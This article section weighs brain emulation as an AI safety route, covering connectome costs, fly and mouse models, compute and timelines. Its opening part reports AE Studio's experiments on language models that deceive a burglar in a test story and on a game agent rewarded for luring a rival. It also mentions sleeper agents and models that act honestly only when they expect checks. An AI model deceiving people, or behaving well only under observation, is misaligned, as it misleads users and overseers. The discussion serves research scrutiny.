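AE Studio's project has the most direct connection to AI safety, but it uses no brain data. It draws on neuroscience research showing that parts of people's brains respond similarly when they are in distress and when they see someone else in distress. This overlap is greater in people who have performed extreme acts of altruism and smaller in people with psychopathic traits. Carauleanu and colleagues reasoned that an AI system with more overlap of this kind might be less likely to deceive.

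They trained three open language models, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 27B and CalmeRys 78B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. For each pair of prompts, one about the model and one about Bob, the burglar in the test story, the researchers compared the model's activity at one layer. Training then minimised the average squared difference:

L = (1/n) Σ (a_self,i − a_other,i)²

Nothing in this formula rewards an honest answer. The researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. All the training took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor. They then gave each trained model 250 versions of the burglar story, repeating the process with five random starting points.

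The next table adds two harder tests to the results for the original story. In one, the researchers changed the burglar's name, the model's aim and the wording of the question in seven combinations. In the other, the model and Bob are looking for a key so they can escape. The last column gives scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a general test of how well a model answers questions.

| Model | Deception, original story | Seven variations (average) | Escape story | MT-Bench |
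|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.8% → 59.2% | 7.26 → 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 8.81 → 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 100% → 0.8% | 100% → 0.5% | 8.96 → 8.50 |

The two larger models' honesty carried over to the new story, but they lost a little general ability. The smallest model lost no general ability but still deceived Bob in most of the escape stories. In an earlier version of the paper, Carauleanu and colleagues reported a drop from 95.2% to 15.9% for the Mistral model. The effect is similar, but the different starting rate suggests that the results of such tests depend on how researchers set them up.

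It is less clear what the models learned. In one example from Carauleanu and colleagues, the untrained model sends Bob to a bedroom with a plastic fork to keep him away from an expensive espresso machine in the dining room. After training, the model names the dining room but adds, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." The answer is correct, but the explanation is odd for a model that has become more honest. Training may have changed which room the model names but little else about how it interprets the situation.

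The researchers compared their method only with a request to be honest, not with ordinary training on examples of honest answers, so the experiment can't show whether the method works better than that simpler training. In Gemma, overlap did not change on the measure they used for the other two models. They then looked at a different set of layers and found more overlap there. The method may well have worked as intended in Gemma, but choosing the measure after seeing the result weakens the evidence.

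They also tested small agents in a simulated game. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the real goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows it. The researchers trained one blue agent with a reward for luring the red one to the fake landmark, and another without that reward. After they retrained the deceptive agent for more overlap, it behaved much more like the honest one, even though it was still earning rewards for deception. Measuring overlap also let them tell the original deceptive and honest agents apart, with 94% accuracy from a few hundred rounds and 100% from more.

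The definition of overlap explains much of why the results look impressive. The researchers compared the blue agent's activity when the red agent was out of range with its activity when they put the red agent within range. An agent that scores well on this measure hardly reacts to the other agent, so it can neither lure a rival nor help one. The honest agent had no reason to pay attention to the red one, so it is not surprising that the measure distinguished it.

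Published criticism concerns the same weak point. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which proposes a more formal method partly inspired by self-other overlap, calls the original "primarily intuition-driven" and points out that it depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others. AE Studio's researchers had acknowledged this difficulty in *Self-Other Overlap*, the post that introduced the method, where they wrote that they did not yet know how to ensure that a word such as "you" activates the model's representation of itself.

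The case for the method is that a capable model could learn to act honestly only when it predicts that someone will check, and training that rewards only outward behaviour might never correct this. Changes to the model's internal activity could be harder to fake. But a capable model would still distinguish itself from its user, and if its goals conflicted with the user's, more similar activity on a few kinds of sentence might not stop it from pursuing its own.

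Carauleanu and colleagues suggested a relevant test using "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to hide a harmful behaviour until a particular signal appears, but left it for future work. Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models, although repeating the original training would take about an hour on a single processor.

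## The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025

Foresight also helped pay for a survey of the field, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In November 2024, Maximilian Schons, a physician who runs a research consultancy, and Isaak Freeman, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory at MIT, set out to write a good article about brain emulation. They soon realised that they had no basis for half their claims, because the evidence was scattered across hundreds of papers and private conversations. Their notes grew into a 175-page report.

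Three specialists joined them as authors. Niccolò Zanichelli had been in the hi-fi group at Berkeley, Philip Shiu had built a working model of a fruit fly's brain, and Anton Arkhipov models mouse cortex at the Allen Institute in Seattle. They published a preprint in October 2025 and the final version in January 2026. Another 41 experts contributed, including Sandberg, Payne, Collins, Andregg and Mineault from Foresight's workshops. The project's web page lists Foresight, Fieldcrest Ventures and Schons's company as funders, but the preprint lists only Fieldcrest. It is unclear how much Foresight gave.

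Schons became interested in brain emulation through AI safety, hoping that AI models would share human values if people could transfer thought and behaviour to them directly from brains. By 2026 Schons was less certain of this because AI was developing so fast, and thought emulation might be more valuable as a tool for studying the brain and its diseases.

The project was separate from the second roadmap that Sandberg, Koene and Thiergart had been working on at Oxford. None of them is an author of the 2025 report, though Sandberg called it "the most useful quantitative update I've seen" on the original roadmap. The 2025 report covers the technical topics that the Oxford group had wanted to cover, but leaves out ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality. The Oxford group had also planned an appendix on AI safety, while Schons and his co-authors mention alignment only as one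 motive among several. It is unclear whether the Oxford group finished its roadmap.

### What counts as an emulation

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 divides brain emulation into three parts: recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its structure after death, and running a model built from both. Modellers use some of the recordings to set the model's parameters, such as how readily each neuron fires, then test whether the finished model can predict the rest. They then give the model a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. A mismatch in either test helps them decide what to measure next.

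The authors keep Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation, and add a minimum standard for an emulation. In the final version's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a minimal emulation must:

- include approximately all the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate wiring diagram, down to the synapses
- have different types of cell
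- use at least "point neurons", which have a voltage but no shape
- run on the timescale of individual spikes

A model that meets this standard is only a candidate. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 proposes assessing separately how faithfully the model matches the animal, by measuring its predictions.

The most important omission is plasticity. The preprint includes a scale for it, from fixed synapses to the growth and pruning of connections, but a model could meet the minimum in the final summary without being able to learn. A human emulation of this kind might follow a conversation, since ongoing activity can hold information for a while, but it could not form a lasting memory, so it would make a poor alignment researcher. The minimum also leaves out a body, hormones, and other chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons sets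 a stricter standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires all of these.

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 also changed its definition of "whole brain" after the preprint. In the preprint, a model qualified if it included 90% of the neurons. But about 68 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, so a model could have left out almost half the neurons in the rest of the brain and still qualified. The final version requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, which closes most of this loophole.

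### Wiring maps are ahead of activity recordings

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* preprint estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. It describes such numbers as hard to pin down.

The main technical finding of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 is that improving emulations depends more on experimental data than on faster computers or better algorithms. The report found no experiment that had recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons, even in a worm. The table shows the largest share of neurons that scientists had recorded at once in each animal, alongside the progress in mapping its wiring.

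| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About 50% | About ten complete maps |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 1% | Complete for both sexes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1–2% | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | Close to 0% | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain |

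Even these percentages overstate how much the recordings capture. Calcium imaging usually takes between 1 and 30 images a second, too few to catch every spike, and most recordings last minutes or hours. The animal often has to keep its head still, so it shows very little of its normal behavior.

The gap between imaging brain tissue and recording brain activity will probably widen. Laboratories can preserve dead tissue and spend years imaging it, or add more microscopes, but they have to record a living brain in real time. Schons puts the best current rate in mice at about a million neurons, each measured 20 times a second. Measuring all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would require 700 times as much data. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 estimates that data collection has grown fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a 700-fold increase would take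 about 40 years. Schons expects 20 to 50 years for the mouse, and thinks recording every neuron in a human brain could take centuries or prove impossible.

Any emulation of a mouse or a person before then will have to rely on structure-to-function translation. Schons cites some evidence that this can work, from an experiment on slices of mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength. But a modeller needs to know more than the strength of synapses, and nobody has shown that the result holds across brain regions, individuals or species.

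Schons suggests how to collect enough examples to train an AI system to do the translation. Experimenters would record from two cubic millimetres of each mouse's brain for about ten hours, then map the same tissue with molecular labels. One cubic millimetre would come from the same region in every mouse, so the system could learn how individuals differ. The other would come from a new region each time, until the samples covered the whole brain.

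Schons does not know whether a working prototype would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 "cubic-millimetre-hours" of data. Each mouse would supply 20, so the prototype could require 5, 50 or 500 mice. At the $0.5–5 million per cubic millimetre that Schons hopes for, 500 mice would cost between $500 million and $5 billion. The $50–100 million proposed for a feasibility study would pay for 50 mice only near the low end of that range.

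### Why start with flies and fish

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 recommends starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons. In a fly or a young fish, scientists could come close to recording the whole brain, stimulate chosen neurons to see the effects, and map the same individual's wiring and molecules. They could then repeat this with dozens of animals.

Such a dataset would help settle arguments that have run since the Oxford workshop. Modellers could remove glia or chemical signals from a model that included them. If its predictions got no worse, they could probably omit those features for that species. They could also hide half of the recordings and test how well the structure alone predicted the hidden half. Without these answers, the builders of a mouse emulation would have to guess what to measure, at a much higher price.

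Schons's budget for an insect is about $100 million. It includes $25 million for recordings from 50 animals, $50 million for their connectomes ($1 million each), about $10 million for a virtual body and related experiments, and a reserve. At the 2025 price of about $100 per neuron, one fly connectome would cost $14 million and 50 would cost $700 million, so the budget depends on much cheaper mapping. It has a question mark instead of a figure for additional experiments on plasticity and chemical signalling. These may be the hardest parts, so $100 million looks more like a minimum.

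Critics of emulation often ask why nobody has emulated *C. elegans*, even though its wiring diagram has been available for forty years. Schons replies that the worm is hard to record despite its small size. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its width every second and bends its body into shapes that tracking software cannot follow, so the best recordings of moving worms capture less than a third of their neurons. This is a fair explanation for the lack of data and a reason to prefer zebrafish, which are transparent when young. Schons considers zebrafish the animal most likely to be emulated first.

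Success with a fly might not carry over to mammals. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) points out that individual flies have very similar brains and that the wiring largely determines what their circuits do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. A model with fixed synapses could therefore work for a fly but fail for a mouse. Experimenters should test small-animal models on learning as well as reflexes, even though learning is the part of the budget nobody can yet estimate.

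### The worm, fish and mouse models

Working models of the worm have existed the longest. In the 2010s, a volunteer project called OpenWorm combined the worm's wiring with models of its cells and body. In BAAIWorm, a newer Chinese model, the body's movements also change what the worm senses, so it can crawl towards a simulated chemical. Schons describes the models' behaviour as limited and often inaccurate.

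simZFish, a model of the larval zebrafish, connects a simple network to a virtual body and eyes, and reproduces the fish's response to moving patterns. Its developers also tested it in a swimming robot. The project that recorded and then scanned a single larval fish has also produced ZAPBench, a benchmark for predicting the fish's future neural activity. In early 2026 Schons expected the fish's connectome to be ready within the year. Modellers could then check whether knowing the wiring improves their predictions.

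Mouse models still cover only parts of the brain. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that one model covered 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, about 0.3% of a mouse's neurons. The start-up Eon Systems nevertheless planned to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Schons's budget allows five years for the mouse's connectome alone, and without a connectome Eon would have to guess almost all of the wiring.

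### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

The fruit fly has the most convincing model so far. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of a female fly into a network of 127,400 point neurons. When neuron j fires, it changes the voltage of neuron i by

ΔV_i = w × s_j × n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and s_j is +1 if j excites other cells or −1 if it inhibits them. Software had predicted s_j from the images. Neuron i's voltage leaks back towards its resting level, but if enough signals arrive first, the neuron reaches a threshold, fires and resets. Every neuron follows the same rule with the same settings. The team took most of the settings from earlier work and adjusted only w, the effect of a single synapse.

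They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

A harder test used living flies. The team bred flies in which light would activate one chosen type of neuron, and did this for 106 types in or near the feeding circuit. They compared each fly's response with the model's prediction:

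| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* repeats the 95% figure for how accurately the model "predicted motor behavior", but this test covered only one movement. Only 14 of the 106 types had any effect on the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87%. The better evidence is that ten of the model's eleven positive predictions were correct, which is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number.

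The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so it cannot show what happens when an inhibitory cell quietens one that is normally active. It also missed a cell type called Usnea, which flies need for feeding. Shiu and colleagues found that disabling a gene that cells use to make neuropeptides, a class of chemical signal, had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea. A wiring diagram does not show such signals, as Bentley had warned at Oxford.

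### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon, where Shiu now works, showed a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. Shiu also owns shares in the company, which he disclosed in the final version of the 2025 report. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the demonstration as a cycle that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
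2. The connectome model calculates how activity spreads through the brain.
3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

Eon Systems built its simulated fly mostly from published parts, including Shiu's brain model and an existing simulated body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a few and set by hand how strongly each affects the body. The leg movements came from separate controllers that developers had trained to imitate real flies. Vision had little influence on behaviour, and learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing. Eon acknowledges all this and does not consider the simulated fly proof that structure alone can account for everything a fly does.

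The brain model may not meet the report's minimum standard. The published version of the model has about 91% of the fly's neurons, which is enough to count as a whole brain under the preprint's definition but not under the final one. The model's neurons also differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, so it captures very little cell diversity.

A later experiment shows that a lifelike body can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to a simulated fly. They linked the fly's body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and Brunton and colleagues argue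 that randomly connected neurons would have worked as well as the worm's.

The same objection applies to how Eon's fly walks, which is evidence about its trained controllers and not its brain. It applies less to the fly's decisions to eat or groom, because those pass through circuits that Shiu's team tested. Eon could settle the question by shuffling the connections, as Shiu's team did, and seeing which behaviours remain, but its account includes no such test.

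On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (2026). The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now trace commands from the brain towards the muscles instead of assigning them by hand. Two days later, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra had a simulation of the map's 166,700 neurons steering a fly in the video game Minecraft, according to the Chinese news story *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (新智元, 2026).

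Other hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. In some, a flexible trained program produced the behavior and the connectome was irrelevant. AI has made such projects quick to build, but running the complete loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

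### The price of a connectome

The authors collected prices for connectomes over forty years, counting everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Adjusted for inflation, the cost per neuron was:

| Project | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | About $16,500 |
| Fruit fly | About $214 |
| Zebrafish larva, 2025 | About $100 |
| Mouse, 2025 | $1,000 or more |
| Projection for 2030 | About $1 |

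The price is projected to fall much faster than it has so far. Between the worm and the zebrafish, it halved about every five years. To fall from $100 to $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months, and mouse neurons start from a higher price. The projection depends on software or barcodes making human proofreading almost unnecessary. The latest complete map, of the male fly, offers little support for this so far. People spent 44 years of working time proofreading it, or about 32 minutes per neuron, slightly more than for the female brain. However, much of that work predates the best new software.

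The three-page overview *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) marks two budgets on a price chart. A mouse connectome is marked at $1 billion, or about $14 per neuron, and a human one at $100 billion, or about $1.16 per neuron. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price of a large scientific project, the cost per neuron would have to be about one cent.

The authors also published a budget calculator, in which users choose an animal and an imaging method and can change the assumptions. Schons's guide gives results for a mouse from a similar template. It assumes a five-year project, $50 million worth of microscopes, 1,000 graphics processors and very little proofreading. Setting up costs F = $150–250 million, and each brain then costs m = $30–90 million. If the project maps N brains, the average cost is

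C = F / N + m

Using the midpoint of each range, one mouse connectome would cost $260 million, five would cost $100 million each, and ten would cost $80 million each. The price for ten is $1.14 per neuron, close to the projection for 2030. Schons also suggests that the average cost could fall below $50 million, but this would take at least eight brains even with the lowest figure in both ranges.

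These results agree with the Berkeley workshop's estimate of $30–400 million for a mouse, but not with its estimate for a human. The Berkeley participants estimated $2–4 billion for an entire hi-fi human emulation, while Schons expects the first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion, and later ones tens of billions.

The estimates differ mainly because they scale up the cost of mapping a mouse brain in different ways. Schons multiplies that cost by about 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons, and keeps current microscope and storage prices. The Berkeley figure is based on the assumption that a human neuron costs far less to map than a mouse neuron, even though it needs more imaging. Schons's method is easier to defend but still very rough. Multiplying the guide's $200–300 million for a first mouse connectome by 1,000 gives $200–300 billion, so $100 billion is best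 read as an order of magnitude.

### When a mouse or human emulation might arrive

The Allen Institute's article and Schons both estimate that a good emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish will take three to eight years. All of Schons's later projections depend on that success. The first convincing mouse emulation would then cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions, though either could cost ten times as much. The human figure is lower than the $100 billion that a connectome alone would cost at current equipment prices, so it holds only if mapping becomes much cheaper first.

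These would also be generic brains, without any known person's values. Schons expects developers to combine data from many individuals and regards copying a particular person's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step.

Schons projects a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s, assuming generous funding and no major setbacks. Since recording a whole mouse brain will probably take longer than that, both dates depend on structure-to-function translation working. The guide's more conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which would put the first human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

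## Whether emulation could arrive in time, and whether pursuing it adds to the danger

Emulation can reduce the danger from AGI only if it arrives before AGI, or soon enough afterwards to make a difference. The Berkeley participants' estimates, counted from 2024, put a lo-fi human emulation at about 2031 and a hi-fi one between 2034 and 2039. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

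| Milestone | Date | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI, as a target |
| Lo-fi human emulation | About 2031 | Berkeley participants |
| Hi-fi human emulation | 2034–2039 | Berkeley participants |
| First convincing mouse emulation | 2030s, or up to ten years later | Schons |
| First human emulation | Late 2040s, or as late as the 2090s | Schons |

The Berkeley dates depended on funding starting in 2024. There is no public sign that anyone has funded human emulation on that scale. If a project began in January 2027, the same estimates would put lo-fi emulation in 2034 and hi-fi emulation between 2037 and 2042.

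OpenAI could miss its target for an automated researcher by five years and still reach it before the earliest date for hi-fi emulation, though an automated researcher is not the same as AGI. In *AI #195*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, Zvi (2026) thought in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

Two of the plans presented at Oxford, McIntyre's and Dalrymple's, were meant to be fast enough for dates like these. Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", allowed ten years from 2023. Sandberg and Thiergart later joined a published dialogue about his plan, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, whose organiser called the plan "huge if true". One thread discussed barcoding as a possible obstacle.

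AI could also bring emulation forward. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to drive much of the further progress in connectomics. How much this helps depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If a project needs P years of work that AI cannot hurry and S years that it can do k times faster, the total is

T = P + S / k

If AI made the Berkeley group's ten years of development ten times faster but did not speed up the five years of construction, the project would still take six years. Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, because so much of the work is handling tissue.

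### The missing rules of learning

The most detailed case that emulation will come too late is in a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Its author relied mainly on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and used Anthropic's Claude for many of the calculations and most of the appendices, so the numbers need checking. The author expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. Because Schons's dates for a human emulation are later, the author sees almost no chance of emulation coming first.

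The author also thinks the emulation Schons has in mind would fall short of what safety requires, because it would be a generic brain that could not learn. Brains change on several timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and its synapses can weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after use. Lasting changes in synaptic strength take minutes to hours, and new connections form over days or weeks. Neuroscientists have good equations for the fast changes. The slow changes depend on genes, proteins, hormones and sleep, and nobody has general rules for them. The author expects a model without the slow changes to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

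Getting the rules slightly wrong might be worse than leaving them out. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory. An emulation with small errors in its rules could be like the original person on a drug that never wore off. If it seemed normal in its first week and then drifted, it could mislead the people relying on it, whereas a copy that failed at once would not.

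The rules are hard to measure because microscopes that can resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so they show each synapse only once. The author proposes growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them, killing them at chosen moments and recording their state. Each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

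Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. The memo estimates that the human brain has 100 to 1,000 distinct types of neuron. If there are 1,000, a million measurements would provide 1,000 per type. Researchers have used between 1,000 and 10,000 measurements to fit detailed models of a single signalling pathway, so the cheaper programme might not collect enough. Neurons in a dish also have no brain around them, which was the weakness of the organoids in Dalrymple's plan.

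Researchers could try to calculate the rules from chemistry instead. In the best benchmark the author found, simulating ten seconds of activity in one signalling pathway in one dendritic spine (the bump on which a synapse sits) took about 2,400 processor-hours. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many such pathways.

### What superintelligent engineers could speed up

The author then asks how long emulation would take if AGI already existed and worked on it. Software problems such as proofreading would more or less disappear. The physical stages would remain, and most of them would have to follow one another:

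| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Work out the rules by which neurons respond and learn | 3–12 |
| Scan at least one mouse, emulate it and check its behaviour | 2–4 |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 |

The stages add up to 7 to 20 months. The author gives about six months as the most optimistic total and thinks more than a year is realistic.

Even a year may be too short. The author estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would require 16,000 fast light-sheet microscopes, so scanning one in four months would require 48,000, and in two months 96,000. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The estimate also assumes that LICONN's tissue preparation can be combined with much faster optics, which nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution. With the ordinary microscope that LICONN's developers used, scanning a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

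The author expects factories to build the microscopes while other teams work out the rules neurons follow. That could save time, but somebody would have to commit billions of dollars before any mouse emulation had worked. If the emulation then showed that the scan was missing an important molecule, the teams might have to change the staining and the instruments.

### How many emulations could run

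The memo's computing estimate starts from one of the more detailed models in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The model divides each neuron into five compartments and updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. A neuron needs 3.45 million operations a second and a synapse needs 80,000, so a human brain needs

(8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6) + (1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second

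Synapses account for 98% of this. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 67 × 10^12 operations of the right kind per second. Its advertised speed is much higher, but that applies to the dense matrix arithmetic in language models, which suits a brain's scattered connections badly. Dividing gives

1.4 × 10^19 / (67 × 10^12) ≈ 209,000 chips

This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't account for moving data. Reading every synapse's 16 bytes 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second. At about three terabytes a second per chip, that would take nine million chips.

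A better program would avoid most of this work. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so at nearly every update of a synapse, no signal has arrived. The program could leave each synapse alone until a signal arrived, then calculate in one step how the synapse's state had decayed since the last one. The author estimates that this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and the number of chips needed would then depend on how much memory each one had.

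Here the memo's figures do not fit together. The author says that the synapses' data would fill 3 to 5 petabytes and that 10,000 to 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each could hold it. But 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips and 5 petabytes would fill 62,500. An appendix shows where the lower numbers come from:

| What the chips must hold | Petabytes | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses that cannot learn in the long term | 2.7 | 34,000 |
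| Synapses that can learn, at full precision | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| The same, with only the basic data at lower precision | 4.4 | 55,000 |
| The author's pessimistic case | 3.5 | 44,000 |
| The author's central case | 2 | 25,000 |
| The author's optimistic case | 1 | 12,500 |

Only the last two cases are well inside the stated range, and both depend on deleting weak synapses. Reducing 3.5 petabytes to 2 means deleting about 43% of all synapses, and reducing it to 1 means deleting about 71%. The author acknowledges that nobody has validated such deletion for detailed brain models. Until somebody does, 37,500 to 62,500 chips is the safer estimate for an emulation that can learn.

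The author takes forecasts of the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents, and supposes that emulations get 1% of it:

| End of year | World stock | Emulations at 20,000 chips each | Emulations at 37,500–62,500 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 million | 20 | 6–10 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 50 | 16–26 |

At $2 per chip per hour, the smaller machine would cost $40,000 an hour to run and the larger ones $75,000 to $125,000. The author estimates that a senior human expert costs about $200 an hour.

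Speed would make up for some of the expense. To run at five times the speed of a biological brain, the machine would have to simulate each tenth of a millisecond of brain activity in 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, the arithmetic for the neurons would take 11 microseconds, leaving 9 for everything else. More chips would shorten the arithmetic but add to the communication that Andregg warned about at Oxford. The largest simulation the author cites had 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips and ran at about 1/120 of real-time speed. An emulation at five times real-time speed would have to run about 600 times as fast as that simulation, with more complicated neurons.

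If engineers managed to run 16 to 26 emulations at five times human speed, a project would get 80 to 130 person-years of thought per year, about as much as a medium-sized research institute. At that speed, each emulation in Salamon's example of a four-year lead would get twenty years of work instead of four thousand.

Later versions might need far less computing power. Joe Carlsmith's central estimate, from 2020, is that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, 14,000 times fewer than the detailed model needs. Developers might get closer to that figure by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. But to check that the imitation matched the person over months or years, they would have to run the original emulation for that long. It would also be doubtful, as with a lo-fi model, whether the smaller network had human values.

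These costs mostly count against using emulations as workers. The author also rejects using them as working examples of human values for AI developers to study, because language models already contain much information about what people value and researchers can simply interview people. This objection is weaker, because an AI system can describe human values accurately without sharing them, and an emulation might show how a brain turns knowledge of right and wrong into motives. A commenter on a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that an AI could learn human values by studying an emulation, even one that ran too slowly to be useful. Slow emulation would then not be a problem, but a faithful copy would still be needed before the important decisions about AGI.

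### Partial emulations as a hazard

If emulation arrived too late, the money would be wasted, but another LessWrong essay from 2026 argues that the research is harmful by default. The essay has no evident connection with Foresight's workshops, but it takes much of its evidence from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Foresight helped fund.

The essay's author would welcome a true human emulation, and thinks one could improve itself and then protect humanity from unaligned AGI. The objection concerns what happens on the way:

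1. A true emulation needs everything that makes a brain intelligent and everything that makes a person humane.
2. Researchers will obtain these things piece by piece, because some are much harder to measure than others.
3. Long before the emulation is complete, some of the pieces will be useful by themselves.
4. AI developers can take those pieces and train them to do valuable work, whether or not the result is human.
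5. A project that gets only part of the way therefore hastens AGI without providing any protection from it.

The essay uses "partial brain emulation" very broadly, to include a model of one brain region, an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and even the tools and knowledge for making such models. If a cautious team emulated a mouse before trying a person, the emulated mouse would be harmless, but another laboratory could copy its cortex, make it many times larger and train it for any task.

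The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends learning from small animals how structure relates to function, then applying the results to larger brains. The essay's author worries that researchers will use machine learning to fill the remaining gaps. It is much easier to find a component that works than the one a human brain uses. The result might act like a particular person for thirty seconds but learn by an artificial method that engineers chose because it performed well. Its later beliefs and wishes would increasingly come from that method, so it would lose the human character that was supposed to make it safe.

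The danger depends on what the engineers train the component to do. If they train it to predict measurements of real neurons, including neurons it has not seen, those measurements limit what it can become, but very little limits it if they reward the whole emulation for good performance. The danger is greatest for slow learning, where measurements are scarcest.

The author considers several ways to avoid the problem and finds them unconvincing. A project would be hard to keep secret, since it would need many specialists for many years. A team might try to copy a brain without understanding any of it, but in practice it would have to build and test partial models. It could also leave out long-term learning and emulate only fast electrical signals, but the author thinks such a copy would be about as useful as an existing language model.

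A commenter on the essay suggested organising many short-lived copies of a person into a larger system, each doing a small part of the work. This resembles Shulman's idea of restarting emulations from a saved state. The essay's author doubted that copies accurate for two minutes, or even thirty, could solve a hard problem this way, but thought five to ten hours more plausible and a month probably enough. If these guesses are right, a useful copy would probably need at least some of the slow learning that researchers understand least.

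Another commenter answered that AI companies are making their systems more capable without help from neuroscience, so leaks from emulation research would hardly matter. The essay's author replied that this undermines the plan. If an emulation could protect the world from AI, it would presumably have some decisive ability that AI lacked, and a partial emulation might give that ability away. This is a good answer to anyone who expects emulations to outthink AI, but it has less force against people who want emulations for their character, because a company looking for a more capable system would gain little from the circuits behind loyalty or guilt.

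The historical evidence is reassuring up to a point. The LessWrong memo lists twenty major ideas in deep learning and finds that neuroscience directly led to only two, the neural network itself and the convolutional network, both from before 1990. The essay does not dispute that neuroscience has contributed little, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have understood so far. Companies are now looking for more ideas in the brain. The essay points to Flourish, which has $500 million and wants to find the brain's "core algorithm", and to Astera Neuro, which has a similar aim and budget. Netholabs is now also aiming at general intelligence.

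### Whether brain maps are safer than brain theories

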